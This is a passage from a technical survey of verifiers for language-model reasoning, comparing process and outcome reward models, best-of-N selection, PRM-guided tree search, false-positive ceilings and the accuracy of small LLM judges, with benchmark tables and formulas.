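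These generators wrote fairly short solutions, and models that reason at length are harder to improve on. The survey cites work in which the internal signals of generators such as DeepSeek-R1 chose answers better than a separate PRM did, by at least 3.3 per cent. The AceMath reward models mostly did worse than a plain vote at choosing among answers from a small reasoning model.

### Fourteen subjects instead of one

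*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most closely matched comparisons. It tests four verifiers built on the same base model: a standard ORM, a standard PRM, a generative PRM, and a generative ORM, which writes out a check of the whole solution and gives one verdict.

In mathematics, all four verifiers were trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 candidate answers from a 7-billion-parameter generator. The standard PRM beat the standard ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had also found, and the smaller of two standard ORMs lost to a majority vote. Both generative verifiers beat the standard PRM, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM, so writing out a check helped more than scoring each step.

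For other subjects, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, with candidate answers from five generators of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The generative ORM was the best overall, the standard ORM and PRM were about equal, and the generative PRM was the weakest. The pattern was the same when they rebuilt the verifiers on two other base models. The generative ORM also led on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM on answers from one generator and matched it on answers from another.

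Lee and colleagues had the generative ORM write ten checks per candidate and averaged the verdicts. This took 0.057 seconds per candidate, compared with 0.0005 for either standard model. They recommend a standard PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and speed matters, and an ORM when solutions are long or labels are noisy.

Lee and colleagues took their training data from the VersaPRM project, which is often cited in favour of PRMs. In that project, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard PRM on MMLU-Pro questions, with a language model labelling the steps. According to Lee and colleagues, the project showed that training on many subjects makes a PRM much better at choosing answers across those subjects. But it covered only standard PRMs. When Lee and colleagues trained their own verifiers on one subject at a time, the standard ORM lost slightly more accuracy than the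 standard PRM, and the generative verifiers lost little. Training on many subjects therefore helps reward models that only output scores, whether they score steps or whole answers.

### Long solutions and noisy labels

Lee and colleagues explain the PRMs' weaker results partly by the length of the solutions. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, and one rejected step rules out the whole solution, it will accept 90 per cent of sound five-step solutions but only 55 per cent of sound thirty-step ones. An ORM judges each solution once, whatever its length.

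They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed bound. The ORM's bound depends on an assumption about how much its errors vary, so the proof doesn't rule out that a real ORM is less accurate on long solutions.

On MMLU-Pro, both PRMs lost accuracy on longer solutions relative to the ORMs. Lee and colleagues then correlated each verifier's gain over the majority vote in each subject with that subject's average solution length. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the standard PRM, 0.32 for the standard ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 can easily arise by chance, so only the generative PRM's figure is convincing.

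Longer solutions also give the generator more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. Most PRMs are trained on data in which every step after the first error is labelled wrong, so they tend to reject such solutions. Lee and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, about 15 per cent of the total. The PRMs were particularly bad at recognising these answers as right, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones.

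But a solution in this group may have reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, without ever correcting the mistake. A PRM that rejects such a solution has judged the reasoning correctly, even though the answer is right. The ORM's verdict is more useful to someone who only needs the answer, though a teacher would probably prefer the PRM's. The ORMs' accuracy dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs weren't simply recognising familiar answers.

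The PRMs also had worse labels in the comparison across subjects, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps, while the ORMs learned from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the standard PRM's accuracy fell sharply. The generative PRM tolerated the flipped labels, but like ThinkPRM, it trained only on written checks that matched every step label, and long solutions seldom passed this filter. That left about 94,000 training examples, mostly from shorter solutions, compared with 172,000 for the generative ORM. Having Gemini 2.0 Flash refine the labels, or loosening the filter, let more examples through but did not improve the answers the PRM chose.

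A PRM trained on accurate step labels in all 14 subjects might have done better. But those labels would require experts in law, medicine and a dozen other fields, so developers are more likely to face the conditions that Lee and colleagues tested.

### From mathematics to data analysis

An agent that analyses data also works in steps, but each step is an action, whether writing code, running it on real files, reading the output or deciding what to do next. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that PRMs built for mathematics score these steps wrongly in two ways.

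Process reward models (PRMs) can miss what Qiu and colleagues call *silent errors*, where the code runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. In one example, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone on a map of planned roads, and the software output confirmed that the image had been saved. The buffer wasn't in the image, but the PRM marked the step correct because it could read only the text.

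The PRMs also penalize harmless mistakes. An agent that has not yet seen a file may guess the name of a column, get an error message and then look up the right name. A mathematics PRM tends to give the wrong guess a very low score, although the error gave the agent information it needed.

Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that can run its own code on the files before scoring a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error that ruins the analysis, and 0.5 for a mistake the agent can recover from. Its training set has just over 7,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the steps, and its labels matched human judgement in 86 of 100 spot checks.

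The main test used 16 candidates per task from Qwen3-235B, a generator almost 60 times the size of DataPRM. The first task set, DABStep, contains questions about business data, and the second consists of 78 data-analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench.

| Chooser | Size | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | n/a | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge | n/a | 36.9 | 24.4 |
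| Qwen3-235B judging its own steps | 235B | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen team's mathematics PRM | 7B | 24.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen team's mathematics PRM | 72B | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| ThinkPRM | 14B | 34.0 | 17.9 |
| GenPRM | 32B | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| DataPRM | 4B | 40.9 | 25.6 |

DataPRM beat the 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM by nearly 12 points on DABStep. Every mathematics PRM did worse on both sets than voting, which needs no verifier. DataPRM's lead over the other methods was much smaller. On DABStep, it beat voting by 2.9 points and the generator's own judgement by 1.1. On ScienceAgentBench, it solved one more task than either judge.

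Running code explains only part of DataPRM's lead. A version that could only reason in writing still scored 38.9 on DABStep, far ahead of the mathematics PRMs. DataPRM's 4 billion parameters don't include the other models it calls to read images or long documents. The comparison had no ORM trained on the same tasks, so the results are stronger evidence for training a verifier on its subject than for scoring steps.

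Transfer from mathematics is sometimes better than this. Lightman and colleagues' PRM chose well in chemistry and physics, ThinkPRM beat a standard PRM on programming problems, and the NVIDIA selector trained on mathematics was almost as good at code as the one trained on code. In all these cases, the written solution contains everything needed to check it, whereas in data analysis, whether a step is right can depend on the contents of a file that the verifier has not opened.

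### Measuring how well a verifier finds errors

Choosing among candidates tests a PRM only indirectly, so researchers also measure whether it can find mistakes. The standard test is ProcessBench. If a is a verifier's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and c its accuracy at accepting correct ones, its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

A verifier that approves everything has c = 1 and a = 0, so it scores zero. A verifier gets no credit for naming the step after the real error.

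When ProcessBench appeared in 2024, PRMs did badly on it. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), they mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and general models prompted to criticise each step did better. PRMs that reason in writing have since closed that gap. Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier has an F1 of 85.2, level with the best prompted models.

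Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report scores in *LeanPRM* for small verifiers and large prompted models under the same instructions. They trained two verifiers from Qwen3-4B by the same recipe, one on PRM800K and the other on 10,264 written proofs whose steps they had labelled with the proof checker Lean. Besides ProcessBench, the tests included PRMBench, which targets particular weaknesses of PRMs, and IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs of olympiad problems.

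| Verifier | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench (first error found, %) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
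| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing scores 50. On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on PRM800K comes within two points of the best Claude model. On olympiad proofs, it is only slightly better than guessing and trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 28 points. Skill at checking short solutions with a final answer does not carry over well to proofs, even within mathematics.

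Models of very different sizes score similarly on PRMBench. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model finds 42.5 per cent of first errors, and none of the much larger models reaches 50 per cent. These scores may reflect disagreement over what counts as an error as much as a lack of skill. PRMBench's usual scoring, for example, treats only the faulty steps as wrong, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had instructed every model to mark all steps after the first error wrong as well. They therefore measured the share of first errors found instead.

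ProcessBench counts missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while Lean rejects any step it cannot confirm. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference partly explains why the Lean-trained verifier does worse on ProcessBench. Its labels are also noisy. When they had Claude Opus 5 review samples of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it judged 26 of the 60 flagged steps to be sound.

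*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends error-finding to agents that use software tools. It contains 984 decision points collected from four older benchmarks. At each one, the verifier sees what the agent has done so far and two possible next actions, and must pick the better one. In one case, a user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action is a copy command that gives the files' full paths, which is sensible, but this tool can copy only within the current folder. The right action is to change folders first.

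| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a PRM | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| ToolPRM, 4B, fine-tuned on written reasoning | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
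| ToolPRM, 4B, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The mathematics PRMs average about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Li and colleagues trained their own 4-billion-parameter verifiers on part of BFCL and ToolSandbox, and the best one has the highest average of all. But its lead over the large models comes entirely from BFCL. On the other three sets, it averages 76, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku average about 85.

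Oddly, every prompted model scores below 50 on BFCL. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were also two of the three models that had checked the labels, and they may have agreed too often when asked to confirm that one action was better. If some BFCL labels follow a convention peculiar to that set, a verifier trained on its examples would learn the convention.

GTA and ToolTalk are better tests of what the small verifiers learned, because neither was in their training data. On these two sets, fine-tuning on written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.6 per cent relative to the untrained Qwen3-4B, while reinforcement learning raised it by 21.8 per cent.

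### Do good error-finders choose better answers?

In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones may not match its performance in use, including best-of-N selection. They recommend testing each reward model on the task it will be used for.

A verifier that scores higher on ProcessBench can still be worse at picking correct proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had each of their two trained verifiers accept or reject 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, then picked one of the accepted proofs at random. The verifier trained on PRM800K scored 8 points higher on ProcessBench than the Lean-trained one, but its picks were correct 33.2 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for the Lean-trained verifier. Both are small gains over a random choice from all 16 proofs, which would have been correct 32.4 per cent of the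 time.

The PRM800K verifier was too lenient. It accepted about 79 per cent of the proofs, although people had graded only about 30 per cent as fully correct. Even if it had accepted every correct proof, a random pick from those it accepted would have been right only about 38 per cent of the time. A verifier that gave finer scores could have ranked the accepted proofs, so the pick would not have had to be random.

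A verifier with a high F1 can also choose poorly on the kind of problem that the benchmark contains. For example, a problem might have one correct candidate and three wrong ones. Verifier P scores the correct one 0.90 and finds the first error in two of the wrong ones, but gives the third 0.95. Its F1 on these four solutions is 80, but best-of-N picks the wrong answer. Verifier Q also scores the correct candidate 0.90 and rejects all three wrong ones, but places each error a step too late. Its F1 is zero, but best-of-N picks the right answer. Selection depends on how the verifier ranks candidates for the same problem, not on exactly where it places the errors.

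This helps explain why PRMs with very different F1 scores did almost equally well when Ding and colleagues used them to choose among eight candidates. The pool of candidates also limits the difference, because every verifier does equally well when all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

ToolPRMBench scores are a better guide to selection. Li and colleagues used several of the models to choose among eight samples on GTA and BFCL. Models with higher ToolPRMBench scores brought larger gains, while those that scored below 50 per cent often gave the agent worse results than no selection. One likely reason is that ToolPRMBench requires a choice between two actions in the same situation, so it measures ranking directly. The models also ranged from worse than chance to very good, which makes a correlation easier to see than among verifiers of similar quality.

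## How many candidates can an imperfect verifier usefully choose among?

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. Past some point, extra candidates stop helping and can make the final answer worse.

### The false-positive ceiling

Take a system that draws candidates one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. For a given problem, let p be the share of the generator's candidates that are correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each draw produces an accepted correct answer with probability pt and a false positive with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

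$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The number of draws does not appear in this formula, so drawing more makes the verifier more likely to accept something but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, accepted answers are correct 66 per cent of the time if p is 0.3, but only 19 per cent if p is 0.05. Even in the second case, pass@100 is over 99 per cent, so a perfect verifier would almost always find a correct answer among 100 candidates.

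On hard problems, reducing false positives helps far more than accepting more of the correct answers. At p = 0.05, halving f to 0.1 raises the figure from 19 to 32 per cent. Raising t to 1, so that the verifier never rejects a correct candidate, raises it only to 21 per cent.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and p, t and f stay fixed, so it applies to one problem at a time. It also assumes that the system returns a single accepted candidate. A vote among all the accepted candidates can exceed the ceiling. At p = 0.3, two-thirds of them are correct, so a vote over enough of them will almost always be right. At p = 0.05, the vote succeeds only if the false positives are spread over several answers, none more common than the correct one.

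A graded score also changes the result, because the system can raise its cut-off. Best-of-N in effect raises the cut-off as N grows. Suppose a verifier behaves as follows at three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Accuracy at p = 0.3 | Accuracy at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | 66% | 19% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 81% | 34% |
| Very strict | 5% | 2% | 52% | 12% |

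The strict cut-off helps because it removes a larger share of wrong candidates than of correct ones. The very strict cut-off does harm because this verifier gives a few wrong candidates near-perfect scores. At p = 0.3, only about one candidate in 34 passes the very strict cut-off, so best-of-N starts to depend on these near-perfect scores once N reaches a few dozen. If the verifier never gave wrong candidates its highest scores, best-of-N would keep improving as N increased.

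### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Cobbe and colleagues saw this decline in 2021. On GSM8K, the accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then fell. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is *over-optimisation*, in which raising a score further stops improving the quality it is meant to measure. It can also happen when developers train a generator on a verifier's scores.

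Their partial remedy was to let the highest-scoring candidates vote, so that a wrong solution with an unusually high score has only one vote. Results were best when the top three to five of 100 candidates voted, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly, which would help explain why a large enough search could find wrong solutions that it rated highly.

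The turning point varies by verifier. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the PRM's lead over the ORM was still growing at 1,860 candidates per problem.

### Why later attempts are less trustworthy

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used programming problems to test the ceiling. Their verifier was the short set of unit tests that came with each problem, and they used a much larger set to check which accepted programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to whole numbers. It passed the short set because those tests contained only whole numbers.

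Weaker generators produced more of these false positives. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct 75 per cent of the time and a stronger model's first attempts 85 per cent, no amount of resampling will let the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

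False positives also became more common in later attempts, which is surprising at first, because each attempt is independent of the ones before it. The reason is that the system solves easy problems early, so the problems that reach a fifth or tenth attempt are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. The generator solves 58 per cent of problems easily, with an 87 per cent chance per attempt, and has a 13 per cent chance on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through their formulas gives:

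| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| Second, if the first was rejected | 83% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| Third, if both were rejected | 97% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

Another attempt still raises the total number of correct answers, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false positive is. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the system should stop after two. If a false positive does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one. Above about five times as much, it should not attempt the problem at all.

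The measured results were similar. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for false positives was small, the best number was much higher for some models, because their false-positive rates rose more slowly.

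These human-written tests never rejected a correct program. A learned verifier sometimes rejects correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones, but the ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

### Searching with a PRM

A PRM can also guide a search during generation. Beam search keeps the few highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, and *greedy search* keeps only one. *Best-first search* always extends the highest-scoring partial solution, even if it had set that one aside earlier.

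*Monte Carlo tree search* repeatedly follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds possible next steps, and has the generator complete the solution from there. It scores the finished solution and uses the result to update the average score of every branch it followed. It also sometimes visits less explored branches, in case their early scores were misleading.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator and the Qwen team's PRM of the same size.

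| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4 |
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7 |
| Greedy search, 6 possible next steps | 71.6 |
| Greedy search, 20 possible next steps | 71.2 |
| Beam search, best version | 71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search, best version | 48.1 |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 79.8 |

No search method beat best-of-8, even though the searches generated considerably more tokens. Greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not. Best-first search did worst, perhaps because it stops at its first complete solution, leaving no others to choose from.

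Sampling more next steps to find a high-scoring one didn't help either. Greedy search did slightly worse with 20 possible next steps than with six. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps until the expected rise in score no longer justifies sampling another, and its best version reached 71.4 per cent.

They trace the problem to the scores of early steps. The PRM's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also weaker on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data. Best-of-N with the last-step score uses only the more reliable late scores, whereas beam search has to use the less reliable early ones to decide which partial solutions to discard.

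The study covers only one generator and one PRM. Setlur and colleagues did get large gains from beam search with verifiers they trained to measure progress, so the outcome may depend on what the step scores measure as well as how accurate they are.

### When the highest score is an error

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain mathematically why a search can follow a wrong step. They call a partial solution *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A PRM's score is the partial solution's true value, plus a systematic bias of limited size, plus random noise with a normal distribution. Greedy search goes wrong when a non-viable partial solution gets the highest score. For any number a, the chance of this is at least

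$$\Phi(a)^{N_v}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{N_w}\right]$$

Here N_v and N_w are the numbers of viable and non-viable partial solutions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Γ is the largest lead that a viable partial solution has over a non-viable one before noise is added. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first factor is the probability that no viable partial solution gets noise above aσ. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable partial solution gets noise above aσ + Γ.

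Suppose one viable partial solution leads every non-viable one by two standard deviations. It loses 8 per cent of the time against a single non-viable rival, 41 per cent against 15 and 62 per cent against 63. Each rival is unlikely to receive a large error, but adding rivals makes it more likely that at least one does, and the search then picks that one.

However, more sampling normally also finds more viable partial solutions. If four of the 64 are viable instead of one, the chance of failure falls to 20 per cent, lower than with one viable solution in 16. Under these assumptions, a larger sample does harm mainly when it adds wrong partial solutions without adding viable ones, as can happen with a weak generator. A steady decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw is more likely to come from systematic errors, which make some kinds of wrong solution score higher than any correct one.

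Search also repeats the risk at every step. If a greedy search has a 3 per cent chance of dropping its last viable partial solution at each step, it still has one after 20 steps only 54 per cent of the time. Beam search is safer. If it keeps four partial solutions, it loses every viable one only when at least four non-viable ones outrank them all. After that, even accurate scores at later steps cannot recover the viable ones.

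### Keeping different partial solutions

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is *maximin search*, which needs no further training. It assumes that a PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, so keeping several near-copies is risky. If the PRM has overrated one, it has probably overrated them all. The search therefore keeps the set of m partial solutions that maximises

$$\sum_i q_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}$$

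where s_i is a partial solution's score, q_i is 1 if the search keeps it and 0 otherwise, and K_ij measures the similarity of two partial solutions, from 0 to 1, using the PRM's internal representations. B sets the size of the penalty. If the PRM's errors vary smoothly enough between similar partial solutions, the penalty equals the largest total error it could have made on the set. Maximin search thus maximises the lowest total value consistent with the scores.

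Suppose the search can keep two of three partial solutions. The first scores 0.90, the second is nearly the same and scores 0.88, and the third takes a different approach and scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. Let the similarity be 0.95 between the first two and 0.2 between either of them and the third, with B at 0.5. The first two together are then worth 1.78 − 0.99 = 0.79, while the first and third are worth 1.70 − 0.77 = 0.93, so maximin search keeps the first and third.

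Joo and Klabjan tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and two small generators. On 500 MATH problems, the accuracies were:

| Generator and number of candidates | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

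Maximin search came first in every row, although with the Qwen generator it only tied with best-of-N on both years of the AIME. Its selection step added only 0.27 per cent to the running time with 16 candidates. The paper's summary gives an average relative improvement of 17 to 35 per cent over PRM beam search, but the scores in its results table work out at 3 to 28 per cent. Much of that improvement comes from the AIME, where scores are low and problems are few. A rise there from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent is an 88 per cent relative improvement, but it means solving only between two and three more problems.

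A separate test supports the explanation for the gains. Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. PRM beam search lost 12.7 per cent of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4 per cent.

### Revising candidates instead of discarding them

Step scores can also guide the revision of complete solutions. In one system, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b writes ten candidates, and the same model, prompted to act as a PRM, scores their steps. If a few candidates hold most of the total score, the software copies them and drops weaker ones, but no candidate may fill more than 30 per cent of the places. The model then proposes a revision of each candidate. The software always accepts a revision that scores at least as high as the original, and sometimes accepts one that scores lower. A revision that halves the score, for example, has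 a 42 per cent chance of acceptance. Accepting some lower-scoring revisions makes a single scoring error less likely to decide the outcome. After five rounds, a weighted vote picks the answer.

On the 2025 AIME, a majority vote over the original ten candidates scored 76.7 per cent, and weighting the vote by the PRM's scores raised this only to 77.8. Accuracy reached 90.0 per cent after the five rounds of revision. On the 2025 HMMT, accuracy rose from 58.9 per cent with the plain vote to 75.4 after revision.

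Most of this gain seems to come from revising the candidates, whether or not a PRM guides the revision. A rival method that repeatedly merges candidates without a PRM scored 87.8 per cent on the AIME and 77.8 on the HMMT, using about 60 per cent as much compute as the PRM-guided method. The PRM-guided method scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.4 per cent to the rival's 68.6. It used nearly eight times as much compute as the ten-candidate vote, and it was not compared with a larger vote that used the same amount.

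### More samples or more checks?

Computation spent on checking candidates could have produced more of them instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of computation at equal cost. Their verifiers were generative ORMs. If the system draws S candidates, checks each one V times, and each check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

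$$S(1+\lambda V)$$

For their trained verifiers, λ was 2. Checking 16 candidates 32 times each therefore cost as much as generating 1,040 candidates without checking any.

The comparison favoured voting until the budget was large:

| Model, used as both generator and verifier | Test | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
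| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The gains are small for tests of this size. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8 per cent is about five problems, and 2.5 per cent of the AIME is less than one. Singhi and colleagues used the verifiers only for best-of-N. A weighted vote might have needed less computation, because it would have used the agreement between candidates as well as the verifiers' checks.

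Voting is hard to beat when there are few candidates because its accuracy rises quickly as more are added, but with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH it levelled off at around 128. Beyond that, checking the candidates is more useful, especially when the most common answer is wrong. On the hardest MATH problems, the trained Llama verifier improved on voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms. On the 2024 AIME, it almost doubled the accuracy of voting, but took 256 times the computation.

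Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger budget between candidates and checks. For the Llama verifier, the best number of candidates grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per candidate grew as the budget to the power 0.39. A system with ten times the budget should draw about 3.7 times as many candidates and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

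These figures do not apply to standard PRMs, which score candidates without generating text. A PRM of the generator's size needs roughly as much computation to read a candidate once as the generator used to write it, so checking every candidate about halves the number the system can generate with the same total computation. A much smaller PRM adds little computation.

Generative PRMs need the most computation, because they may write a long check for every step of every candidate. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, treats the choice of which steps to check as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The system uses earlier results to choose each check and shares information between related steps, so it can focus on candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. On three sets of mathematics problems, GICA matched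 the accuracy of checking every step. It needed 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster.

*Guided by Gut*, by Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, avoids the computation of running a verifier by using the generator's own confidence in each step to guide a tree search. Reinforcement learning makes that confidence more reliable. This training requires access to the generator's weights, and a generator can be confident in a wrong step.

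## How closely do small judges match large ones?

A smaller judge is cheaper to run but may make more mistakes. The size of the gap depends largely on whether the judge is given the correct answer to compare against. With that reference, some cheap models match the best ones at deciding whether a candidate answer is right. An arbiter choosing between conflicting answers usually has no reference, and without one, small judges tend to accept more wrong answers and change their verdicts more often.

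### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers compare a judge's verdicts with those of a larger judge, with people's opinions, or with answers known to be correct. A judge can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges in all three ways. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its ratings of summaries correlated best with people's. But it came ninth at rating conversations, where the paper compared the judges' ratings with those of two much larger models. Either the different task or the different standard of comparison could explain the drop.

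Agreement with a larger judge is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, because both judges can make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a fast, cheap judge called Jev with three LLM judges. According to the test's labels, Jev was confident but wrong in 84 cases. When the LLM judges reasoned at medium or high effort, their median verdict was wrong in the same way in all 84. A test that used those median verdicts as the answer key would have marked Jev correct in each of these cases.

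People's opinions are the right standard for matters of taste, such as which of two essays is more persuasive. On factual questions, people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, so an arbiter's verdicts should be checked against the correct answers. Written proofs have no answer key, and grades from expert mathematicians are the closest substitute.

Even against correct answers, the plain percentage of agreement can mislead when most candidates are wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are wrong. A judge that rejects everything agrees with the answer key 80 per cent of the time. Another judge accepts 15 of the 20 correct candidates and 15 of the 80 wrong ones. It also agrees 80 per cent of the time, but it is far more useful. *Cohen's kappa* separates the two by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

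$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the judge would reach by accepting the same number of candidates at random. For the judge that rejects everything, both are 0.80, so κ is 0. The other judge accepts 30 per cent of candidates, so p_e is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, and κ is 0.47. Their balanced accuracies also differ, at 50 per cent for the first judge and 78 per cent for the second.

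### With the correct answer in view

In their test of correctness, Laddha and colleagues gave each judge a question, the reference answer and a candidate answer from one of two generators. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and none had special training as judges. One setting limited the judge to 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and the other allowed up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Each judge made 64,824 judgments per setting, across eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

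| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy with 10 tokens (%) | Accuracy with 8,192 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |

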